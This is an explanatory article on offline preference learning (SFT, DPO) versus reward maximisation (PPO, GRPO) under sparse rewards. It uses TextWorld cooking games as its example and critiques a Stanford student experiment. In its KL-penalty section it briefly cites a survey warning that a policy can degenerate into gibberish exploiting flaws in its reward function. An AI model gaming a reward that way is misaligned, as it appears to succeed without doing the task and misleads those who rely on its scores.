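# Offline learning from curated preference data versus reward maximisation in sparse-reward environments

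## Rewards, preferences, and offline and online training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to increase them. This works well when rewards are frequent, but in many tasks they are rare. A robot assembling a part, or a language model doing a long piece of office work, may receive only one reward, at the end. An untrained agent that never finishes the task gets zero every time and has nothing to learn from.

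One proposed remedy for sparse rewards is to train the agent only on a fixed set of comparisons prepared in advance. Each comparison shows two ways of behaving in the same situation and marks one as better. Advocates argue that, on long tasks with rare rewards, this works better than having the agent search for reward itself.

Offline preference learning and reward maximisation are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Preference learning trains on comparisons instead of rewards. Usually, an expert rather than the environment supplies this signal, and the dataset stays fixed instead of growing as the agent acts. The rarity of rewards is another variable, set by the task designer. An experiment that changes all of these together can show that one combination outperformed another, but not which change made the difference.

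### A cooking game as the running example

A text-based game describes a place in words and waits for the player to type a command. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a software library that generates such games automatically for training agents. In its cooking games, the player has to locate the kitchen, read the cookbook, fetch the ingredients, process them as the recipe directs, prepare the meal and eat it (*The Cooking Game*, TextWorld documentation). In the sample game that *LeDeepChef* (2019) reproduces, the kitchen has a cookbook and an empty fridge, and the recipe calls for a red hot pepper. Suppose the pepper is in the garden and has to be fried. A good run then takes seven commands: read the cookbook, go to the garden, take the pepper, go back, fry the pepper, prepare the meal, eat the meal.

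The rule by which the agent picks its next command is its *policy*, written $\pi$. Here the policy is a language model, which gives every possible command a probability. One complete run, from the opening description to the last command, is a *trajectory*, and the *horizon* is the number of steps a run takes: seven for the good run above, many more for an agent that wanders. The agent never receives the full state of the game, only a description of the room it is in and the results of its own commands. A sensible policy therefore has to choose on the basis of the whole history. (Standing at the stove with a pepper, the agent can only know that frying is right if it read the recipe some commands ago.)

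A language model writes a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a step can be either a token or a whole command. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the cooking game, counting each command as a step is more natural. In the preference formulas below, $x$ is the situation and $y$ is the agent's response, which can be one command or a whole run.

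In the cooking games that *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022) describes, the agent earns one point each for collecting a required ingredient, completing a cutting or cooking step in the recipe, preparing the meal and eating it. A recipe that requires only a fried pepper is therefore worth four points. The agent earns no points for reading the cookbook or walking to the garden.

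This is a *sparse reward*, one that is zero at almost every step. Côté and colleagues say that text games usually give one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps, even when the player takes the best possible route. A designer could make the reward sparser by giving one point for eating the meal and nothing before it, and the examples below assume this version. TextWorld tracks the exact state of each game, so a designer can also reward intermediate progress. Two experiments on the same game may therefore differ in how sparse their rewards are.

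Reward maximisation means training the policy to raise the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This sum doesn't identify which actions led to the reward. When the agent earns a point for the meal, it can't tell from the point alone that reading the cookbook helped and opening the empty fridge did not. Working out which actions contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as the horizon grows.

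### Imitation, PPO and GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, puts the common training methods for language models into one frame. Simplified a little, each method changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ the history before it. The gradient term is the change of weights that makes the action more probable, and the coefficient $c_t$ sets the size of the change and its sign. The methods differ in where the trajectories come from and in how they compute $c_t$.

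Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on expert trajectories with the coefficient set to 1 throughout. This makes every expert command more probable, whether it was decisive or arbitrary. SFT requires no reward or interaction with the environment. It also provides no examples of mistakes, so the model learns about bad commands only indirectly, as their probabilities fall when those of the expert's commands rise.

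PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has the agent play with its own policy and bases the coefficient on the *advantage* $\hat A_t$, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected at that point. A second network, the value function, provides the expectation by learning to predict the reward still to come. If it predicts a 10% chance of a finished meal when the agent arrives in the garden and 30% once the agent has taken the pepper, the one-step estimate of the advantage of taking the pepper is 0.2, ignoring discounting, even though the agent has received no reward yet. PPO is meant to spread a late reward back over earlier steps in this way, which depends on the value function having been trained on enough finished meals to make such predictions.

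The "proximal" part is a brake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the original paper, warns that unconstrained maximisation would lead to an excessively large update, and replaces the plain objective with

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

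Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that played the games, and $\rho_t$ measures how far the action's probability has moved since. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain, and neither does lowering a bad action's probability by more than a fifth. The new policy then plays the next batch of games. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a low-compute approximation to a trust region, which is a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy.

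For language models the value function is a burden. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, and that it must make a prediction at every token although usually only the last token carries a reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the paper introduced, drops the value function and compares attempts with each other. The agent makes $G$ attempts at the same task, earning rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

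$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If two of eight attempts at the cooking game end in an eaten meal, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so in a successful run it reinforces the visit to the empty fridge just as much as the frying. Useless commands average out only over many attempts, so the group has to be fairly large, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per maths question. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from that game.

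Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. In the example, a single success out of eight would get 2.65 instead of 1.73. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

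The source of the rewards also varies between versions of GRPO. The original version scored each answer with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) likewise uses a rule-based checker. In the cooking game, the game itself serves as the checker.

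### From preferences to the DPO loss

A reward attaches a number to one piece of behaviour, whereas a preference only ranks two. To learn from rankings one needs an assumption about how they arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every output $y$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) depends on the two scores:

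$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the higher-scoring run is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, and comparisons within one situation can't reveal the absolute level of the scores, however many are collected. Two very poor runs, one slightly better than the other, produce the same kind of record as two excellent ones.

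The older way to use such data has two stages. First fit a reward model to the comparisons, choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Then train the policy on that reward model with PPO. The second stage does not maximise the score alone. Its objective is expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

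The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only for behaviour like that in its training data. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without the penalty, the policy may degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, and GRPO in its original form adds it to the loss. There is less reason to use the penalty when the reward comes from a checker that the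 policy cannot exploit, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes three steps.

**Step 1: solve the objective.** For any score function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

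$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the output's score, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are the same. An output with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its score. In practice the formula can't be used by itself, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write.

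**Step 2: turn it round.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

**Step 3: put this into the Bradley–Terry model.** The winner and the loser answer the same $x$, so both scores contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the difference. What remains involves only policies. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\Delta_w$ for the winner's log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ for the loser's. Choosing the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable then means minimising the DPO loss:

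$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs. Each of the two log-ratios measures how much more probable an output has become since training began, and $\beta$ converts the difference between them into a score gap.

For example, the agent is at the stove with a raw pepper and has read the recipe. The preference pair ranks "fry pepper" above "eat pepper", but the reference policy gives these commands probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. Training starts from the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied preference for frying is 50%. If training swaps the two probabilities, the implied preference rises to only 53% with $\beta = 0.1$, so minimising the loss continues to raise the odds of frying over eating. Those odds would have to grow to nearly 500 million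 times their starting value for the implied preference to reach 88%. A small $\beta$ therefore allows a few pairs to move the policy very far from the reference.

Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that is largest when the implied scores rank the loser above the winner. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. Unlike SFT, this method includes bad commands explicitly and gives them a negative coefficient.

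DPO and the two-stage method therefore have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences. With a limited set of pairs, one method may get closer to that optimum than the other, and the results depend heavily on how well the pairs and the starting model cover good behaviour. Lanchantin and colleagues also note that no theorem links a given drop in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward.

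A long game also requires choosing whether $y$ is a whole run or a single command. If $y$ is a whole run, the hidden score can be the final reward. If $y$ is a single command, the score cannot be the immediate reward, because frying the pepper and opening the fridge both earn zero in the strict version of the game. It must instead represent how well the game tends to go after that command, which is the same quantity that PPO's value function has to learn from play.

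### Two distinctions that often travel together

"Offline" and "online" describe the data, while "preference" and "reward" describe the training signal, and all four combinations exist. In offline training, the dataset is complete before the first update, while in online training the current policy keeps generating more data. "Offline" and "preference-based" are easily confused because DPO began as an offline method for preferences, whereas PPO and GRPO are online methods that use rewards.

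| | Offline data: fixed before training | Online data: generated by the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference signal** | DPO on fixed pairs | Online DPO, or PPO with a reward model fitted to preferences |
| **Reward signal** | Offline reinforcement learning on reward-labelled data, e.g. QRPO | PPO or GRPO on the task's own reward |

In the cooking game, offline preference training (top left) might use a file of situations in which a solver's command is preferred to another command. In online preference training (top right), the agent plays, a judge ranks its new attempts, and the next update uses those rankings. The variant with a reward model is a hybrid, because the human comparisons used to train the reward model may be old while the behaviour it scores is new. Offline reward training (bottom left) needs only a log of finished games by any player, with their scores. Online reward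 training (bottom right) is ordinary trial and error.

The bottom left cell is less familiar in work on language models, and the DPO derivation shows one reason: $Z(x)$ cancels when two outputs are compared but remains when training uses a single scored output. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate of $Z(x)$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples with $\beta = 0.1$ and normally distributed rewards. Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's own attempts that score no higher. Quantiles of a continuous reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ and training becomes a regression on one scored output at a time. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved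 from an average of 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO and to 30.2% with DPO. QRPO's lead over DPO is small given the margins of error of 1.0 and 1.4 points. The quantiles are also not evenly spread when the reward is only ever 0 or 1, as in the strict cooking game, and the paper derives a separate version for rewards with few possible values.

Semi-online training lies between the two columns. Lanchantin and colleagues control where it lies with a single number $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the data-generating model. Training is online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s$ is infinite, meaning the model is never refreshed. Their experiments also include values of 5, 10 and 100. In the cooking game, this means playing a batch of games, updating the policy $s$ times, and then playing again with the new policy. PPO also often makes several updates on one batch, so training in the right-hand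 column is not always strictly online.

The boundary between the rows is also blurred, because rewards and preferences can each be converted into the other. A reward model turns preferences into rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues turn rewards into preferences for maths by checking the model's answers and pairing a correct one with an incorrect one. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, they skip it. GRPO's advantages would all be zero in the same case. Converting rewards into preferences therefore doesn't help an agent that never succeeds. Preferences can help such an agent only if they come from a person or system with more information than the final reward provides.

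Neither row determines what supplies the signal, either. In the comparison of methods in *DeepSeekMath*, a rule that checks answers labels the pairs for DPO, while a learned model supplies the rewards for PPO and GRPO, though many readers would expect the reverse. Two offline datasets can also differ completely in whose behaviour they contain. Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe draws both outputs of a pair from the reference policy and asks people to choose between them, so the pairs contain things the model already does, whereas a pair built around a solver's command may contain something the model would almost never have tried. Zhao and colleagues organise their whole survey around where trajectories come from, and treat this separately from whether the dataset is fixed.

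For sparse-reward tasks, people most often compare DPO on preference pairs from an expert with PPO on the task's reward. These methods are in diagonally opposite cells of the table, so they differ in both signal and data regime. DPO also has access to an expert in this comparison, while PPO does not.

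## The claim and the text-game experiment behind it

Four Stanford University students made this comparison in 2025, in their final report for a reinforcement learning course. They trained a small language model on TextWorld's cooking games and concluded that offline methods with good data work better than online ones when rewards are sparse. They argued that curated data, especially preferences, can guide an agent more effectively than reward maximisation alone. The report was not peer reviewed, and some of its figures conflict. It is still a useful test case because the students trained enough versions of the agent to show which parts of the claim hold up.

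The claim rests on four premises:

1. An agent learns little from a sparse reward.
2. It learns more from preferences between actions.
3. The preferences are good because an expert or a selection process supplied them.
4. A fixed dataset of this kind is enough, so the agent doesn't need to explore.

These premises can be true or false independently. For instance, if an agent learned to cook by copying an expert's commands, that would support the premises about curation and fixed data, but not the one about preferences.

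### How the students trained and tested the agents

The students generated about 3,000 training games and 500 test games. The games varied in difficulty, for example in how many ingredients the recipe needed and whether the player had to cut or cook them. The test games had new random seeds and new combinations of food and preparation, so an agent could not win by remembering a game from training.

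The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta language model with 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the goal, the history of the game, the current description and a list of the commands the game would accept. The agent had to pick one command from the list, which is much easier than inventing one.

TextWorld supplies the shortest winning sequence of commands with each training game. The students called this solution the oracle and built both offline datasets from it. SFT used only the oracle's commands. For DPO, the students marked the oracle's command as "chosen" and another command, picked at random, as "rejected".

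PPO had no access to the solutions, only to the points it earned in play. The students do not report how many games it played or steps it took.

They also trained some agents in stages, with DPO after SFT and then PPO after both. Success meant a full score, which they put at 4.0 points. These are the results on the 500 test games:

| Training | Success rate | Average score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
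| None (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0% | 1.13 | 56.30 |
| SFT | 37% | 1.88 | 9.96 |
| DPO | 6% | 1.43 | 11.79 |
| PPO | 0% | 0.43 | 17.30 |
| SFT, then DPO | 36% | 1.91 | 8.88 |
| SFT, then DPO, then PPO | 36% | 1.94 | 8.84 |

The definition of success is a problem. The students describe two games as successes in which the agent took an ingredient from the fridge, prepared the meal and ate it, but both ended with a score of 3.0, probably because the maximum score varies between games. Yin and May (2019) used 4,440 cooking games from a TextWorld competition in *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House*, and note that each has its own maximum score. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use ten cooking games with maximum scores from 3 to 11 in *TALES*, a benchmark of text adventures.

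If the students' code checked for exactly 4.0 points, it counted every win in a three-point game as a failure, so the success rates are too low. If it checked for each game's maximum, the rates are right and only the definition of success is wrong. Either way, the average scores are hard to interpret, because three points can mean a finished meal in one game and a few collected ingredients in another.

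### Imitation produced nearly all the gain

SFT on solved games raised a small model's success rate from 0% to 37%, or about 185 of the 500 test games. The model had never seen these games and did no exploration of its own. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 4 percentage points, so chance in the selection of test games cannot explain the gain.

DPO, starting from the same model, reached only 6%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because SFT and DPO both learned from the oracle's commands and used fixed data. DPO only added a rejected command and the loss that goes with it. If preferences were the better signal, DPO should have done at least as well as SFT, but it achieved about a sixth of SFT's gain. The students' training curves suggest that DPO fell short because it mostly made the rejected commands less likely and hardly raised the probability of the chosen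 ones.

The students see a role for DPO as a second stage after SFT. When they used it this way, success stayed about the same and the average run became 11% shorter, which they interpret as greater efficiency. But the average includes lost games, which were nearly two thirds of the total, and a game can be short because the agent lost it quickly. According to *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026), which uses games from the same generator, a wrong cut or a burnt ingredient makes a game unwinnable. In one of the students' own examples, the agent took a yellow bell pepper and cooked it without checking the recipe, and the game ended after three steps. PPO also cut the average run, from 56 steps to 17, and its agent never won a game. The students do not give the average length of won games alone, which would show whether DPO made the agent more efficient.

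DPO's small improvement in score, from 1.88 to 1.91, may not exist at all. To see how much data SFT needs, the students repeated the training with half the dataset:

| SFT data | Success rate | Average score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,300 examples | 36% | 1.916 | 9.96 |
| 3,150 examples | 36.8% | 1.876 | 12.60 |

The SFT row in the main results has a success rate of 37% and a score of 1.88, which match the half-data run after rounding, but its 9.96 steps match the full-data run. The students may have mixed up two rows. If the second table is correct, adding DPO after SFT on the full dataset improved neither the success rate, which was 36% with and without DPO, nor the score, which was 1.916 without DPO and 1.91 with it.

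Halving the data barely changed the success rate, though the runs became longer. The training loss also flattened within about 50 of the 600 training steps. The students suggest that Llama already had most of the ability it needed and that a few examples were enough to bring it out. Results from Cui and colleagues support this. They gave an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B a short prompt without a list of commands, and it earned 21.4% of the available points on their ten cooking games with no training. It got full marks on one game in all five attempts. The Stanford baseline of zero wins in 500 games looks surprisingly low by comparison, so some of SFT's gain may have come from teaching the model to handle the students' prompt.

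### What PPO's zero can and cannot show

PPO's failure is the study's main evidence that agents learn little from sparse rewards. But only the offline methods had the solutions, so SFT's lead over PPO mainly shows how valuable solutions are. An online learner could have used the same solutions as a starting point.

It is also doubtful that PPO failed because it found no reward. The untrained model averaged 1.13 points per game, so PPO should have had some rewards to learn from at the start. Yin and May found that even random choices from the list of valid commands earned 14% of the available points in their cooking games. An agent that never saw a reward would have little reason to change, but the average score of the PPO agent fell to 0.43, less than half the baseline. Unstable training or a fault in the students' custom PPO code could explain such a decline at least as well as sparse rewards.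 (The students specify the instruction-tuned version of Llama only when they describe PPO, so the baseline and the PPO agent may not even have started from the same model.)

The students say that PPO might need orders of magnitude more steps, and earlier work on the same kind of game supports this. Yin and May used deep Q-learning, an online method that learns to predict the future reward of each command, to train a network with no prior knowledge of language. They began with one-room, one-ingredient games and moved on to harder ones. At each stage, the agent gradually reduced its random exploration over up to two million steps. On unseen games it earned 64% of the available points, and about 70% when it favoured commands it had rarely tried. However, Yin and May made the training signal less sparse by subtracting 0.1 points for every step and giving −1 for a lost game.

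More recent experiments show that PPO can teach a small language model to play text games even when the only reward comes at the end. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave their agents 1 point for completing a TextWorld game and 0 otherwise, a sparser reward than in the Stanford study. One of their baselines was Qwen2.5-3B, which is about the size of the students' Llama, trained with ordinary PPO. Its success rate on cooking games rose from 2.5% to 51.5%, although it had trained only on a different type of TextWorld quest. Before training, it won 4% of the quests of that type, so PPO probably had a few successes to learn from.

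PPO's 51.5% shows that it can win games with a 3-billion-parameter model and a reward given only at the end of the game. It doesn't show that PPO is better than SFT, which scored 37%, because the cooking games in the two studies may differ in difficulty. The starting model also matters. Without further training, the newer Qwen3-4B won 69.5% of Singh and colleagues' cooking games, and PPO raised this only to 75.5%.

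The Stanford study lacks an agent trained with SFT and then PPO, without DPO in between. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this combination on simple TextWorld quests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. PPO alone raised success from 17% to 88%, but needed 5,000 games. To compare cheaper options, they fixed a budget and assumed that one demonstration costs as much as ten games of practice. They also tested each agent on harder quests, with twice as many rooms and objects and solutions twice as long:

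| Training on the simple quests | Success on simple quests | Success on harder quests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1,000 games | 54% | 11% |
| SFT on 60 demonstrations, then PPO on 400 games | 85% | 59% |
| SFT on 80 demonstrations, then PPO on 200 games | 95% | 35% |
| SFT on 100 demonstrations | 95% | 55% |

These results agree with the Stanford study on the value of solutions, since 100 demonstrations beat 1,000 games of PPO by a wide margin on both kinds of quest. Wang and Ammanabrolu also conclude that reinforcement learning is essential for generalising to harder tasks, but their evidence is thin. The best mixture beat pure SFT by only 4 points on the harder quests, and the other mixture in the table did 20 points worse than pure SFT. Adding PPO after SFT also had uneven effects, raising success on the simple quests from 71% to 85% with 60 demonstrations but lowering it from 75% to 72% with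 40.

In the Stanford study, adding PPO after SFT and DPO left success at 36%. This is the experiment's fairest test of reward maximisation, because the agent already won a third of its games before PPO began, which gave PPO plenty of rewards to learn from. But without the number of training steps, one can't tell whether PPO had reached its limit or had barely started.

### Whether curation and fixed data were enough

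The students first planned to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, as their expert and to train the small model on recordings of its games. This proved too expensive, and Claude played badly. Models they fine-tuned on its games did worse than they had before fine-tuning, so the students switched to the oracle. The drop in performance fits the premise that data need to come from a good source, although the students give no figures for it.

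Claude's bad play may be due more to the students' set-up than to the model. Cui and colleagues found that, without training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 95.5% of the available points on their cooking games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned 97.3%. The students do not name the version they used, and they mention that prompt changes made a significant difference to their own agents. A better prompt or a stronger Claude model might have given them a usable expert.

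The oracle is also an unusually strong form of curation, because it is never wrong about how to win and comes free with the game. Few real tasks have such a solver, and an engineer who had one might use it instead of training an agent. To test curation itself, the students would have had to compare training on a mixture of good and bad runs with training on only the better runs from that mixture. They would also have had to run DPO on pairs from the agent's own games to find out whether fixed data are as good as fresh data.

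Their final agent, which had gone through all three stages, failed in situations that the fixed dataset left out. In one test game it burned a bell pepper, fried a block of cheese, and then got stuck, repeatedly picking things up and dropping them. It examined the cheese and the fridge about 30 times and had no points after 80 steps. The oracle always takes the shortest route to a win, so its solutions contain no example of getting out of a situation like this.

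## Why maximising a sparse reward can fail

The first premise of the Stanford claim is that an agent learns little from a sparse reward. This could be true because the agent never reaches the reward, which is a problem of exploration, or because it reaches the reward occasionally but fails to identify which actions led to it, which is a problem of credit assignment. A method that solves one problem may not solve the other. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes both as fundamental difficulties in training language-model agents on long tasks.

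### The odds of a first success

Suppose a game offers ten commands at every step, and winning takes six correct commands in order. An agent that chooses at random wins with probability $(1/10)^6$, or once in a million episodes. Each further step makes a win ten times rarer. Real text games are more forgiving, since a player who walks into the wrong room can usually walk back, and a language model doesn't choose at random. But the chances at each step still multiply, so a model's success rate depends heavily on how good it is at single steps:

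| Chance of the right command at each step | Chance of winning | Groups of 16 attempts with at least one win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random choice) | 0.0001% | 0.0016% |
| 32% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 68% | 10% | 81% |
| 90% | 53% | over 99.9% |

The last column applies to GRPO with 16 attempts per task. At a success rate of $p$, a group contains at least one win with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all 16 attempts fail, which happens in more than 98% of groups at a success rate of 0.1% but in fewer than one in five at 10%. Roughly doubling the model's accuracy at each step, from 32% to 68%, therefore gives GRPO about 50 times as many groups to learn from.

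These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. An agent can also average 10% by always winning one task in ten and never winning the others. Every group then consists of 16 wins or 16 losses, so GRPO gets no learning signal despite the 10% success rate.

PPO doesn't use groups, but it has the same problem. If no reward ever arrives, the correct value function is zero everywhere, and once PPO has learned it, all the advantages are zero too. Until then, errors in the value function produce advantages that are pure noise, and the policy can drift or get worse.

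*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a training run that stalled. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects. After several fixes the run was stable, but its average reward went from 0.20 at step 16 to about 0.18 at step 146, when it stopped. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Since the highest reward was about 0.37, the agent must have earned most of its reward for something other than passing tests. The guide attributes the stall to the lack of successes. It also mentions the small training set of about 280 bugs and the difficulty of telling which of the roughly ten turns in an attempt mattered, and a single run can't separate these causes.

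### How the starting model limits training

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) work out how much a model can gain from end-of-task rewards, given what it could do before. Their simplified model writes an answer of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options. Each problem has one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0. Training adjusts only the last layer of the network, which scores each possible next token as a weighted sum of fixed features. Their main assumption is that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token above every other by a margin of at least $\gamma$, as long as the tokens before it are correct. A perfect policy therefore exists, and they ask how many rewards the learner must observe to find it.

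Let $\alpha$ be the base model's chance of answering a problem correctly before training. On problems where this chance is not vanishingly small, a version of policy gradient (the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO) reaches a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ after about

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

checked answers, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The term $1/\alpha$ is the average number of attempts the base model needs for one success.

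Across a set of problems, the hardest ones determine how many attempts the learner needs. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile, $Q(\varepsilon)$, as the base model's chance of success at the cutoff for the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. To bring the average error below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ attempts instead of $1/\alpha$, up to a maximum of $k^N$, the number of possible answers. Suppose the base model is no better than random on a tenth of the problems. Training can then bring the error down to about 10% with fairly few attempts, but going well below that may take $k^N$ attempts, an obstacle called the *base-model barrier*. With ten options and six steps, $k^N$ is a million, as in the game above.

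The barrier applies to any algorithm that receives only final rewards and can sample from the base model, not just to policy gradients. For each such algorithm, some problems require roughly this many attempts. More pre-training isn't an easy way around the barrier either. In the worst case, a base model trained on too few labelled examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ is no better than random on the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. With substantially more examples, it reaches that error without any reinforcement learning.

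Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a small synthetic test with answers of 128 tokens, 32 options per token and 32 clusters of problems. In four of the clusters, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 training steps with a reward only at the end of each answer, the success rate at the centres of those four clusters was zero, while problems with better starting chances improved. When the reward checked every token instead, the average success rate for the four clusters also rose.

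With a check at every token, the learner can try commands at the first step until the checker accepts one, then move on to the second. This reduces the theoretical number of attempts from order $k^N$ to order $Nk$, or from a million to 60 in the example. But a checker that can always detect whether a run is still on the right path has much the same information as a solver. The theory also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake.

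These bounds describe the worst case, so a real agent may do better. Cooking games have many winning runs instead of one, training usually changes the whole network instead of only its last layer, and practice on easy games may help with hard ones.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: the number of rewards the learner must observe and the number of outputs it must sample from the model. They also use a simplified model with fixed features, and measure the starting model by its coverage coefficient,

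$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL penalty. This is roughly the number of outputs one has to draw from the reference policy before a good one turns up. An algorithm that deliberately tries unfamiliar outputs can manage with a number of rewards that doesn't depend on coverage. It can't save on sampling in the same way. In the worst case, a single good output is hidden among the others, and the learner must either draw about $C_{\text{cov}}$ outputs or search an exponentially large space of weights.

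Using fewer reward labels helps when people have to judge every answer. In a text game, the reward takes no extra work once the agent has played, so most of the effort goes into sampling. Online DPO without deliberate exploration has to both generate samples and obtain rewards for them.

The KL penalty also limits what the agent can learn. With a reward of at most 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy can multiply the probability of an output by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An output that starts with a probability of one in a million could reach only about 2%, even after perfect training.

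### Experiments that started from zero

If the barrier matters in practice, training should fail when the starting model never succeeds and work once it sometimes does. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test that rewarded a model for producing a particular quotation. The base model never produced the quotation during training, so its reward stayed at zero. Another version, which had first learned the quotation through supervised fine-tuning, quickly earned the maximum under the same reward.

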